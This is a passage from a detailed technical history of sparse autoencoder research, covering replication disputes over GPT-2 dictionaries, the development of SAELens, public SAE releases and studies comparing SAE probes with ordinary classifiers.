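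Bloom then tested what had kept the latents alive. In the later layers, it was mostly the smaller dictionary size. He had reduced the size when he believed ghost gradients were working, and this hid the fact that they weren't. A correct implementation of ghost gradients did reduce the number of dead latents further. The dictionaries were still quite good, so their scores alone would not have shown that the original explanation was wrong.

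Commenters also disagreed about what counts as a good score. One pointed out that a loss increase of 0.3 is roughly the difference in loss between Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The comparison is inexact because the datasets and tokenizers differ, but Bloom agreed to call his scores good only relative to his previous results. Another commenter replied that monitoring a model or explaining how it does a narrow task does not require preserving the model's overall performance.

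The first commenter replied that almost any method reconstructs well on a narrow enough slice of text. On a single token, one direction is enough, but calling it a feature would explain nothing about the next prompt. A dictionary that works only on slices may therefore not contain the variables the model computes with. This objection weakens claims about mechanism more than claims about usefulness.

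### The disputed reconstruction loss

Sam Marks, who maintained his own SAE library, tried to reproduce Bloom's statistics for layers 1 and 7. The L0 values matched, and two small differences in other statistics came from how they were measured. Marks got a slightly lower explained variance because Bloom had not subtracted the mean activation before computing the total variance, which made the denominator too large. Marks also counted fewer live latents because he used only 8,192 tokens. A latent that is active on one token in 10,000 has a 44% chance of never activating in a sample of that size.

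The reconstruction cross-entropy was a bigger problem. Bloom had reported 3.33 for layer 1 and 3.45 for layer 7. Relative to the original model's 3.3, the corresponding perplexity ratios are:

exp(3.33 − 3.3) = 1.03

exp(3.45 − 3.3) = 1.16

On these figures, inserting the SAE raises perplexity by about 3% at layer 1 and 16% at layer 7, so each SAE is a fairly close substitute for its layer. Marks got much higher losses and called the disagreement "a bit alarming".

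Marks thought it equally likely that the bug was his or Bloom's. He first suspected padding, the filler tokens that bring short passages up to a common length. If Bloom's average had included them, many trivially easy predictions would have made the SAE look better. Bloom replied that his data contained hardly any padding, and he suspected that Marks had taken activations from the wrong place in the model or used a different dataset. But Marks had already checked his activations against those from a second software package. He repeated the test on OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom had used. The squared errors improved, but the reconstruction loss for layer 1 still looked very bad.

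Bloom then ran the comparison the other way, loading one of Marks's dictionaries into his own code, and got terrible scores. He suspected the cause was that his code subtracted the decoder offset from each activation before encoding it and Marks's code did not. When he corrected for this, the scores became reasonable. But Marks's code did subtract the offset, and the correction helped only some of Marks's other dictionaries, so Bloom withdrew the explanation.

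Logan Riggs, who had worked on the 2023 replications, found out why Marks's results differed from Bloom's. Riggs could reproduce Bloom's figures on the first 128 tokens of a passage, but after that the reconstruction got much worse. Bloom had trained and tested his dictionaries on passages of 128 tokens, whereas Marks had tested them on passages of any length. Once Marks restricted his test to 128 tokens, he got Bloom's results too.

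The reason the dictionaries failed on longer text is less certain. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to the residual stream for each position in a passage, so training an SAE on only the first 128 positions leaves out the later vectors. Marks's own dictionaries, for a Pythia model, were also trained on passages of at most 128 tokens but did not fail in this way. Pythia instead uses rotary embeddings, which encode position inside the attention computation. Marks had also trained on passages of varying length, which might have helped. One commenter thought the likely cause was the combination of GPT-2's position vectors and short training passages, but nobody in the thread ran an experiment to separate the two explanations.

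Both sets of figures were correct for the text they were measured on. Bloom's list of training settings included the penalty, the learning rate, the number of tokens and the size of the activation buffer, but not the passage length. The model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, repeats the list. A user who applied the dictionaries to ordinary documents would have got results closer to Marks's. Marks therefore suggested that people report the loss both at the training length and on text of arbitrary length. He could find this out only because Bloom had released the dictionaries and answered questions about his code.

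### From one researcher's code to shared libraries

In the README of *MATS SAE Training*, Bloom wrote that he had not planned to share the code but had heard that others found it useful. SAELens's commit history starts with his first toy-model experiments and continues through its development into a proper software package. It includes fixes for the resampling and ghost-gradient code, and for a typo that had discarded half of the activations. Other contributors added tests and documentation.

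The SAELens library came out of this. An early SAELens README, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, repeats much of the text in Bloom's old repository, and its example still logs to a project named "mats_sae_training_gpt2". It also includes advice that people had previously got by asking, such as that a longer context "seems good" but 128 tokens takes less compute. Later documentation, *SAELens Training* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024), shows how to load one of the GPT-2 dictionaries with a single function call. The code also spread by copying, and *saev*, a library for vision models, started from a copy of a copy of Bloom's repository.

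Marks's dictionary_learning library is built around a general tool for reading and editing activations. EleutherAI's library trains TopK SAEs, roughly following the recipe of Gao and colleagues, and has few options. It computes activations during training instead of storing them, so it needs no extra disk space even for very large models. However, trying several settings is slow because the language model has to run again each time. SAELens users can save the activations once and reuse them if they have enough disk space.

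### What the software decides and what it leaves open

The advice soon went out of date, and the main example in SAELens's current guide, *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, uses none of the three tricks that Bloom credited in 2024. According to SAELens's guide for existing users, version 6 removed ghost gradients and the choice of starting point for the decoder offset, which now always starts at zero. This work was under way by April 2025, when chanind proposed in *Refactor arch configs* (2025) to delete options that were obsolete or poorly documented. Learning-rate warm-up is still available, but the main example sets it to zero and instead phases in the sparsity penalty over the first 5% of training.

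The developers said that so many options had confused and daunted new users. Removing them also prevents some mistakes, because the penalty now always multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder direction. In the earlier two-dimensional example, stretching the third direction halved the penalty. Under the new rule, the penalty stays at 2, since it is 2 × 1 before the stretch and 1 × 2 after it. The bug that Nanda feared had affected his replication therefore could not lower the penalty by stretching directions.

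| Setting | Earlier versions | SAELens version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Dead latents | Resampling or ghost gradients | Ghost gradients removed; the example phases in the penalty |
| Start of the decoder offset | Geometric median or mean | Always zero |
| Length of decoder directions | Optional normalisation | Always included in the penalty |
| Sparsity | User tunes λ | User tunes λ, or chooses k |
| Passage length | User's choice; 128 tokens in the example | User's choice; 256 or 512 in the examples |
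| Amount of data | User's choice; 300 million tokens in the example | User's choice |

The last three rows of the table still require judgement, as do the learning rate, the dictionary size and the layer to study. SAELens's developers warn that the default settings may not be optimal and suggest copying a published SAE's settings, which the library stores in a file next to the weights. They recommend the BatchTopK and JumpReLU architectures, and list the original ReLU design and TopK as legacy. Training a decent SAE for a real language model typically takes a matter of hours on one A100, a GPU common in data centres.

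Copying settings, especially λ, is risky when the surrounding code differs. If the activations in one layer are α times as large as in another, the squared error is α² times as large but the penalty only α times, so the same λ is relatively weaker in the layer with larger activations. Georg Lang suggested to Bloom that this was why L0 rose with depth. Marks, however, understood Bloom's code to divide the squared error by the variance of the activations. In that case the error does not grow, and the same λ is relatively stronger. Another commenter quoted a line of the code that divides by a square root, which would make both terms grow by a factor of α and leave their balance unchanged.

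Anthropic and SAELens now rescale activations to a standard average length before training, so that a given λ has roughly the same effect in different models. No formula gives the right λ, which still depends on how sparse the user wants the SAE to be.

The handling of passage length has only partly improved. SAELens later added a warning that appears when the chosen length is shorter than the passages in the dataset. According to the current guide, longer contexts give better SAEs but slow down training. Neither the warning nor the guide's advice covers the risk that an SAE for GPT-2 may break down completely past the length it was trained on.

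In February 2024, Bloom described avoiding both dead and dense latents as "a bit of an art form". *Methodological disaster zone*, a critical commentary on a Stanford University website, still begins its case against SAEs with the complaint that training them is more art than science. That complaint remains fair for someone who has to choose λ for a new model with no published run to copy, but it is now an exaggeration for a user who accepts the defaults and works on a familiar model.

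### Places to browse and compare dictionaries

A released dictionary is a file of numbers, so users still have to find out what its latents respond to. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, made this much easier. Soon after Bloom's post, the site's developer computed activations for roughly the first 3,000 latents in each of the twelve dictionaries and put them online, and the site later added the rest. Visitors can see the text on which each latent is most active, write a description of the latent and have that description scored automatically, as with one for a *Star Wars* latent that scored 96.

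It is easy to read too much into these pages. Bloom warned that the most strongly activating examples can mislead, and suggested that newcomers look for such cases as a project. Rare latents also have few examples. Bloom's pages drew on 24,576 passages of 128 tokens, or about 3.1 million tokens, so a latent active on one token in a million would have about three examples. However, Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, the entry for Bloom's first dictionary, now lists the context size of 128, which his original post had left out, along with the other settings.

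Other groups added dictionaries for the same model. Researchers in Bloom's MATS cohort released SAEs for GPT-2 Small's attention layers, which often recovered more than 80% of the loss, as they reported in *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists further sets from Apollo Research in May 2024 and OpenAI in June. The larger releases moved on to more capable models:

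| Release | Date | Language model | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom | February 2024 | GPT-2 Small | 12 SAEs with 24,576 latents each |
| OpenAI | June 2024 | GPT-2 Small | SAEs with about 32,000 or 131,000 latents |
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Mainly Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters | More than 400 SAEs |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters | 256 SAEs with about 32,000 or 131,000 latents |
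| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | SAEs for every layer |

Google DeepMind built Gemma Scope because earlier SAE work on modern language models had mostly covered the residual stream at a single layer, and the largest studies used proprietary models. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE, for example, was trained on GPT-4 activations, which outsiders cannot obtain. Gemma's weights are public, so anyone could run the model, load a JumpReLU SAE for any layer and test a claim about it. Much of the critical work from late 2024 onwards used these dictionaries, and few of the researchers involved could have afforded to train a comparable set.

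Llama Scope covers four positions in each of the model's 32 layers: the attention output, the MLP output, the residual stream, and the step from an MLP's input to its output. Each position in each layer has SAEs of two dictionary sizes, for a total of 256 SAEs and about 21 million latents. Its developers also changed the TopK rule to account for the length of each latent's decoder vector when choosing which latents to keep. Otherwise, a latent with a short vector and a large activation could displace one that contributes more to the reconstruction.

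People without a lab's backing now publish their own SAE suites. *SmolLM2-135M Layer-Complete Top-K SAE Suite* has an SAE with 18,432 latents for each of the model's 30 layers. Its model card reports an average explained variance of 0.949 and no dead latents in any layer. Dead latents were a problem in most of the 2023 replications, so this is progress in training, but it isn't evidence about what the latents mean. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, by dams2005, provides SAEs for a recent reasoning model in SAELens format.

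With so many dictionaries available, researchers needed a common way to test them. Karvonen and colleagues designed SAEBench to run the same tests on SAEs from any library. Besides reconstruction and sparsity, the suite covers automated interpretability scores, sparse probes, feature absorption, and whether deleting a few latents removes one concept while leaving others alone. A website run with Neuronpedia lets users plot any of these scores against another for hundreds of public SAEs. Users can easily see when a design does well on one measure and badly on another, which can be hard to see in a paper that reports only two or three favourable measures.

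The suite helps replication mainly by keeping the model, the data and the scoring code fixed. Marks and Bloom spent most of their exchange ruling out differences in those three things. But everyone who uses the suite inherits its weaknesses, and Chanin's audit found that some of its original tests were too noisy to separate SAEs with similar scores. The library developers have also begun to add tests with known answers. The *SAELens* documentation (Bloom, Tigges and colleagues, 2024) now includes tutorials on training and scoring SAEs with synthetic data.

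### A recipe in prose

Anthropic's researchers continued to share advice in written updates. In January 2025 they described how they were training SAEs at the time, as a starting point for outside groups, and noted that they had not extensively tested each decision separately. They gave equations and many settings but no sample code or benchmark results, so others still had to turn the advice into something they could run.

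The method is a version of the JumpReLU SAE with a different penalty. Where zᵢ is the activation of latent i and dᵢ is its decoder direction, the main part of the loss is:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(4 zᵢ‖dᵢ‖)

The function tanh rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1. If ‖dᵢ‖ is 1, a latent active at 0.1 contributes 0.38 to the sum, one active at 1 contributes 0.999, and one active at 10 contributes 1. In a ReLU SAE these contributions would be 0.1, 1 and 10, while in the original JumpReLU SAE, which penalises L0 directly, each active latent counts as 1. The new penalty comes close to counting the active latents. It barely shrinks strong activations, but it still has a slope for weak ones, so training can push those to zero.

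Several other steps keep latents alive. Anthropic's researchers initially set the encoder offsets so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input. They raise λ from zero to its final value over all of training, and they add a very small extra loss for latents that do not fire.

The first published version had the wrong formula for the initial decoder weights. It drew them at random from between −1/n and 1/n, where n is the number of input dimensions, instead of between −1/√n and 1/√n. For a model the size of GPT-2 Small, with n = 768, the limits would be ±0.0013 instead of ±0.036, making the starting weights about 28 times too small. In an ordinary SAE, the recipe sets the encoder from the decoder, so the encoder would have the same error. Someone following the first version might have got a poor SAE without any error message, and would have had no code to compare theirs with. Anthropic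 later corrected the formula and added a note about the change.

Other details were also ambiguous. The notes recommend λ values "around 10" in one place and a default of 20 in another. They define t as the logarithm of a latent's threshold and then give its initial value as 0.1. Taken literally, that makes the threshold exp(0.1), or about 1.1, whereas SAELens's example sets the threshold itself to 0.1. The printed formula for the extra loss on inactive latents uses the latent's value after thresholding, which is always zero for an inactive latent, so the loss would lower the threshold but not train the encoder weights. The name "pre-act loss" suggests that Anthropic's researchers meant the value before thresholding.

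For months, few outside researchers used Anthropic's version of JumpReLU, and most used BatchTopK because the original JumpReLU was hard to train. With the original, L0 often fell little until more than a billion tokens into training, so a run that would eventually succeed looked like a failure. SAELens's developers then implemented Anthropic's version. They found it easier to train, although it has more settings, and it worked on toy data, where they had never got the original to work. In their guide, they advise training the original on at least 2 billion tokens. Users can now switch to Anthropic's version with a few lines of configuration. Anthropic's notes contained nearly all the information from the start, but other people began to use the method only after SAELens's developers had resolved the ambiguities in working code.

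### Instructions for AI agents

AI agents that write and run code are the latest readers of this advice. Nous Research's *Saelens* is a file of instructions that Hermes, the company's agent, loads when a task involves SAEs. Orchestra Research wrote it for version 6 of the library. The file contains code for loading Bloom's dictionaries, training a new SAE, inspecting latents and using them to steer a model, along with target values for the usual scores and fixes for common problems.

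The training example sets λ to 0.00008, the value Bloom used for GPT-2 Small in February 2024 with an older version of the loss. In the current version, that value would make the penalty so weak that the SAE would probably end up with far too many active latents. The SAELens guide's example for the same type of SAE sets λ to 5. The two examples use different language models, but that doesn't explain a 62,500-fold difference. For latents that are hard to interpret, the file recommends raising λ to 0.0001, which would hardly help.

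The example may not run. It places the warm-up setting for the penalty among the general training options, whereas the SAELens guide puts it with the options for the SAE itself. Nous Research's Chinese version of the file is more out of date and still uses options that version 6 removed. An agent can often recover from an error message by reading the library's documentation, but a wrong λ produces no error message. Training finishes normally, and the mistake only becomes visible in the L0 score.

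The file recommends an L0 between 50 and 200, but its examples load from Bloom's set of twelve dictionaries, seven of which have an L0 below 50. As validation, it states that human evaluators found 70% of the latents in *Towards Monosemanticity* "genuinely interpretable", although the blind scores in that paper came from a single author. The training example uses GPT-2 Small with 128-token passages, the combination that led to the disagreement between Marks and Bloom, but the file contains no warning about longer text.

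## Sparse probing against ordinary classifiers, November 2024 to February 2025

Once anyone could download a trained dictionary, researchers could test whether its latents were useful for a task people already did by other means. Probing was a good test because labelled data supply the right answers, an ordinary linear probe is easy to train, and people already use probes to look for properties such as truthfulness or deception. In November 2024 Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and their mentors posted results that favoured SAE probes in several conditions. By February 2025 they had repeated the work on a larger scale and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

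### Why latents might help a classifier

A dense probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B has about 3,500 weights, one for each dimension of the residual stream. When there are fewer examples than weights, some set of weights will nearly always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. With 100 labelled examples, many probes therefore fit the training data, and most of them have little to do with the concept. Training usually picks one by penalising large weights, which is sensible but doesn't depend on what the concept is.

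An SAE probe has far fewer ways to fit the data than an ordinary classifier. If one latent represents the concept, the probe only has to find that latent and set a threshold. This should help most when examples are scarce or one class is rare. It should also limit the damage from wrong labels, since a probe with 16 latents has too few weights to fit 1,024 examples with many random labeling errors. A sparse probe may also be less likely to pick up accidental correlations in the training data, which is why Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose probing for their own test.

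SAE probes also have a disadvantage, because the SAE loses some of the information in the activation. Before the threshold is applied, each latent is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, so a dense probe with enough data can learn the same direction or a better one. Dense probes should therefore perform better when clean data are plentiful. The open question was whether SAE probes would perform better under harder conditions.

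### The test on 113 datasets

For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks range from easy ones, such as whether a text contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran Gemma-2-9B on each text, recorded the activation at the last token in layer 20, and encoded it with JumpReLU dictionaries from Gemma Scope. They repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with a TopK dictionary from Llama Scope.

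To choose latents for a task, they scored each one on the training examples:

sᵢ = |average of zᵢ over positive examples − average of zᵢ over negative examples|

They kept the 16 or 128 latents with the highest scores and fitted a logistic regression to them. The scoring rule favors latents that fire strongly. A latent with the value 20 on 30% of positive examples and 20% of negative ones averages 6 on positive examples and 4 on negative ones, so it scores 2. A latent with the value 1 on every positive example and 0 on every negative one scores only 1, although it classifies perfectly. The better latent will usually still be selected, because so many are kept.

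Five baselines took the raw activation as input: logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours, small neural networks and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The hyperparameters for each were selected from ten settings. The performance measure was AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

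The main comparison simulates choosing a method before seeing the test data. For each dataset, the researchers trained all five baselines, picked the one with the best AUC on validation data, and recorded its AUC on the test set. They then added SAE probes to the pool and repeated the procedure. The change in test AUC measures how much having SAE probes available helped.

This guards against the common error of mistaking noise in the test scores for an improvement. Suppose two methods both have a true AUC of 0.80, and their test scores have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Taking whichever scores higher on the test set gives about 0.811 on average, so the second method seems to add 0.011 even though it contributes nothing.

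The experiments used layer 20, where the baselines performed best, which may have favoured the baselines. The researchers also looked at test scores when they decided which SAEs to use, which may have favoured the SAEs, and they acknowledge this as a slight leak.

### Results in five conditions

| Condition | Range tested | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful, balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Pool with and without SAE probes | SAE probe picked on 14 of 113 datasets; average AUC slightly lower |
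| Scarce data | 20 sizes from 2 to 1,024 examples | Pool with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any size |
| Imbalanced classes | 19 ratios from 5% to 95% positive | Pool with and without SAE probes | No meaningful average gain at any ratio |
| Wrong labels | 11 levels from 0 to 50% flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Logistic regression better on average |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets, 300 test examples each | Logistic regression against one SAE probe | Logistic regression better on average |

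The last two conditions use a direct comparison because the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so using validation results to choose the best method would be arbitrary.

In some settings, the selection procedure picked SAE probes for as many as 40 datasets, but they did no better on the test set. With very few examples, most methods scored perfectly on validation, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke such ties in favour of the SAE, so the pool test at those sizes is close to a direct comparison. They also compared the best SAE probe with the best baseline on test AUC, without any pool, and the SAE probe did worse on average in every condition.

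On Llama-3.1-8B, SAE probes again brought no overall gain in the first four conditions, although they did well on a few datasets. Across eight SAE architectures trained on Gemma-2-2B, from the original ReLU design to Matryoshka SAEs, newer designs had slightly higher probing accuracy, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The shifted datasets show one way latents fail. The researchers translated the text in three of them, and in others they replaced historical figures with cartoon characters or altered the spelling of names. The best latent for "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 after translation into French. The researchers then gave the model the phrase in 15 other languages. The latent was most active on the English version and did not activate at all on the French one. It had detected an English phrase rather than the concept, a difference that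 English data alone could not show.

The researchers also considered whether the SAE probes had learned spurious correlations. For three of the shifted tasks, they had one language model describe the top eight latents and another rank the descriptions by relevance, then dropped the least relevant latents. AUC on shifted data rose by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on another, far less than it had fallen because of the shift. Dropping latents did not help on the third task. The ranking was also unreliable. On the living-room task, the latent ranked last, described as relating to laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC on the French text.

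### How the favourable result disappeared

The November post compared SAE probes with the best baseline on about 60 datasets. SAE probes won in 27% of cases, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 examples. They won on more than 40% of datasets when 30% of labels were flipped, and on more than 60% at higher levels of label noise. Kantamneni and Engels concluded that SAE probes were a useful extra tool, but noted that baselines still won more often than SAE probes when data were scarce.

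*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post signed Subhash and Josh, describes the new results as "substantially more negative". The two had at first been excited by wins on some very noisy datasets. When they picked methods by validation AUC instead of taking the highest test AUC, they could not reliably tell in advance where the SAE probe would win, and a 27% win rate is useful only with that knowledge. They concluded that the earlier wins were probably luck.

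The reversal on wrong labels is harder to explain, because neither version used validation data to choose between methods in that test. Both compared an SAE probe with logistic regression, but the November post used a dictionary with 1 million latents and reported the share of wins, while the paper used one with 16,000 latents and reported average AUC on nearly twice as many datasets. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes. When half the labels are flipped, the labels carry no information and whichever method scores higher does so by chance, so counting wins is a poor measure at that extreme.

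A commenter on the February post argued that even a perfect SAE might do badly on this test, because the model may not represent the concept as a direction at layer 20, or the concept may consist of more than k basic features. A dense probe can still combine many weak clues. The commenter suggested adding other layers to the pool, and a reply agreed that this was fair but predicted it would make little difference. The objection limits what the results show about whether latents are the model's own features, but it doesn't make SAE probes more useful to someone who needs a working classifier.

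### Reading more than the last token

In October 2024, Anthropic researchers had reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at recognising text about bioweapons, a result that still had to be explained. For the SAE probes, they took each latent's highest value across all tokens in a passage, and for the baseline they did the same with each coordinate of the raw activation.

Taking the maximum over tokens discards much more information from raw activations than from latents. Suppose a concept corresponds to the direction (1, 1). Passage A has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), neither of which expresses the concept strongly. Passage B has tokens with activations (1, 1) and (0, 0), and the first expresses it strongly. The maximum of each coordinate is 1 in both passages, so no probe on the pooled activations can tell them apart. A latent that computes x₁ + x₂ and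 activates above 1.5 is inactive on both tokens of A but active on the first token of B. Its maximum differs between the passages because the SAE combines the coordinates at each token before pooling.

Kantamneni and colleagues built a fairer rival, a probe with two learned vectors, q and v:

score = Σₜ aₜ(xₜ · v), with aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the raw activation at token t. The vector q sets how much weight each token gets, and v reads the concept from the activations. They call this attention pooling, after the similar step in a transformer.

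Pooling raised the SAE win rate from 2.2% to 19.6% against baselines that used only the last token. Adding the attention-pooled probe to the baselines lowered the win rate to 8.7%. The paper reports a sample of 60 datasets, but its results table lists 46, and the three percentages equal 1, 9 and 4 out of 46. If those 46 are a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for the 8.7% rate runs from about 3% to 20%.

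The best SAE probe beat the attention-pooled probe on some tasks and lost to it on others. For deciding whether a New York place name is in Manhattan, last-token logistic regression had an AUC of 0.780, the best SAE probe 0.805 and the attention-pooled probe 0.872. For recognising happy tweets, the AUCs were 0.787, 0.853 and 0.851 respectively. Much of the SAE probe's apparent advantage over last-token regression had come from using more of the text.

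Kantamneni and colleagues could not test Anthropic's result because they had no access to its dataset. Anthropic's task may be one of the few on which SAE probes outperform ordinary classifiers.

### Finding faults in a dataset

Latents come with descriptions and example texts, so an SAE probe might also reveal why a classifier works. In one dataset, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. A single latent reached an AUC of 0.82, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that it was active mostly on full stops. The ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about writing style. The latent's automatic description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", would have misled them.

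The researchers made the same discovery with an ordinary probe. At Nanda's suggestion, they ran the logistic regression from this task over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation.

The other case involved wrong labels in CoLA, a widely used dataset that marks English sentences as grammatical or not. One latent responded to ungrammatical sentences, and many of its apparent errors were in fact mislabelled sentences, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco". Logistic regression also found that sentence. Kantamneni and colleagues then relabelled 1,000 CoLA sentences by majority vote of three large language models. The new labels differed from the originals for 25% of sentences, whereas native speakers consulted by CoLA's creators had differed for 13%.

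On the sentences with changed labels, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. The latent therefore reproduced fewer of CoLA's labeling mistakes. On all 1,000 sentences, however, the three had about the same accuracy, so the latent must have been less accurate on the 75% whose labels were not changed. For example, a latent that is right on 60% of the changed sentences and 80% of the rest has an overall accuracy of 75%, and so does a baseline that is right on 30% and 90%.

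Subhash and Josh still found these problems considerably easier to spot with latents, because sites such as Neuronpedia already show what each latent responds to. They also expected the token-listing method to fail when the accidental clue is only the second or third most important thing a probe uses. This practical advantage is the best argument for SAEs in their study, but they did not measure the time saved or test such a probe.

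### Feature absorption

Feature absorption, the problem described earlier with pigs and mammals, is one reason a latent can miss clear examples of its concept. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that in such cases, an inactive general latent does not mean that the property is absent.

In a toy example, activations have two coordinates. The first is 1 for any mammal and the second is 1 for pigs, so a dog gives (1, 0), a pig gives (1, 1), and a chair gives (0, 0). One SAE has separate latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another SAE replaces the second direction with (0.71, 0.71), which stands for "pig, therefore mammal".

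| Text about | Activation | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | (1, 0) | Mammal at 1 | Mammal at 1 |
| A pig | (1, 1) | Mammal at 1, pig at 1 | Pig at 1.41 |
| A chair | (0, 0) | None | None |

Both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. On pigs, the first uses two latents whose activations sum to 2, while the second uses one latent with an activation of 1.41. The sparsity penalty therefore favours absorption. A standard encoder can produce absorption by setting the mammal latent to ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is 1 for dogs and 0 for pigs.

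If 20 of 100 texts about mammals are about pigs, a mammal classifier that uses only the mammal latent misses those 20. The latent is zero for texts about pigs and for texts about chairs, so the classifier's AUC is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. A dense probe can use x₁ directly and reach an AUC of 1.

Adding the pig latent fixes the classifier, but the selection rule may not select it. Here the mammal latent scores 0.8 and the pig latent scores 0.2 × 1.41 = 0.28. If pigs made up only 1% of the mammal texts, the pig latent would score 0.014, and any latent with a slightly larger difference by chance would rank above it. If the training data had no pigs, the pig latent would score zero. The one-latent probe would then classify the training texts perfectly but fail on every pig text at test time.

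This is one way a shift in the data could hurt SAE probes more than dense ones, but it is unknown whether it explains the failures in the study. The "living room" latent did not activate on French text, but Kantamneni and colleagues did not investigate whether a French-specific latent had absorbed the concept or the dictionary had failed to capture it.

### Can the model tell whether a question is answerable?

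In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) examined transfer with a more abstract concept, answerability, meaning whether a question can be answered from what the model has been given or knows. They used an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model and the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries available for it, with 131,000 latents. They selected the single latents that best predicted answerability on 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, and tested them on four other datasets without retraining.

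On SQuAD, the best latents were right about 80% of the time and a linear probe about 90%. Neither method was consistently better on other data. Some latents matched the linear probe on similar questions from another source, but the latents did badly on yes-or-no questions. On questions about the age of real and invented celebrities, a few latents did fairly well and the linear probe did badly. Both methods could recognise equations with an undefined variable. The linear probe's results varied widely across ten random draws of training data, so a single run would have been weak evidence for either method.

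When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they always found a latent with over 80% accuracy. In layer 20, the earlier of the two layers they studied, the good latents for three of the datasets differed from those they had found using SQuAD. So the dictionary contained useful latents, but finding them with the usual search required labelled data from the new setting. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other datasets.

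The researchers suggest two causes, a poor training objective and the splitting of complex concepts across several latents. Absorption would produce the same pattern. They did not test any of these explanations. Their finding of good latents on every dataset is also consistent with a less hopeful explanation. With 131,000 latents to search, some may fit one dataset's peculiarities without representing answerability.

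### A positive result and why it differs

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion the same month in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They classified jailbreak attempts, harmful prompts and toxic text in several languages, using three Gemma 2 models and Gemma Scope dictionaries. Their SAE classifiers scored above 0.8 on macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives each class equal weight. These classifiers often outperformed both a last-token linear probe and a classifier based on word counts.

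Their classifier is very different from a sparse probe. They summed each latent's values over all tokens, set totals above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and fitted a logistic regression to all the latents in the dictionary.

| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Heindrich and colleagues | Gallifant and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 113 varied datasets | Answerability | Jailbreaks, harmful prompts, toxicity |
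| Latents in the classifier | 16 or 128 | 1 to 5 | All, from 16,000 to 131,000 |
| Tokens the SAE classifier reads | Last; all in one experiment | Last | All |
| Strongest rival | Attention-pooled probe | Linear probe | Last-token linear probe or word counts |

SAEs were originally expected to have an advantage because they give a classifier few options, but a classifier with 16,000 or more weights cannot benefit from this. If the SAE helps here, it must be for another reason, perhaps that thresholds make the latents a non-linear function of the activation. Much of the gain could also come from comparing a classifier that uses the whole text with one that uses a single token, as it did on the 46 datasets.

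Kantamneni and colleagues found that replacing latent values with 0 or 1 made their pooled probes worse. Their test was not an exact replication of the method used by Gallifant and colleagues, who applied the threshold of 1 to each latent's sum over the tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues applied it to the maximum and kept only 128 latents. A latent with the value 0.4 on five tokens counts as active if the threshold is applied to its sum, which is 2, but not if it is applied to its maximum, which is 0.4.

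Lamsiyah and colleagues, writing in October 2026, warn against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling. Both teams pooled latents over tokens, so the presence of pooling cannot explain why their results differ. The drop from 19.6% to 8.7% shows that the choice of baseline matters within one study, but the two studies also differ in their datasets, classifiers and selection of latents. A proper comparison would fix the model, layer, data split, number of labels and tuning effort, then vary the other choices one at a time.

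Gallifant and colleagues had already cited the November post as a sign that SAE features can outperform ordinary probes, and Heindrich and colleagues had cited its finding that these features work better with very small or corrupted datasets. A Python package, *sae probes*, now makes the later benchmark easier to reuse. It generates the activations for the benchmark's datasets from a chosen model and layer and runs the tests.

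## Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests, March 2025

While Kantamneni and colleagues were testing SAE probes on 113 datasets, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had built Gemma Scope, was studying one safety task in more depth. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* that dense probes recognised harmful requests better than SAE probes did. They also announced that the team would give SAE research a lower priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects, so the two were not fully independent.

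### The reasoning behind the test

Smith and colleagues were unsure how well SAEs worked because they had no list of true features to check a dictionary against. They thought SAEs were clearly finding some structure, but many of the latents that activate on an arbitrary sentence in Neuronpedia have no clear explanation. By then they considered it clear that current SAEs do not capture a canonical set of the model's concepts, and they were unsure whether such a set exists.

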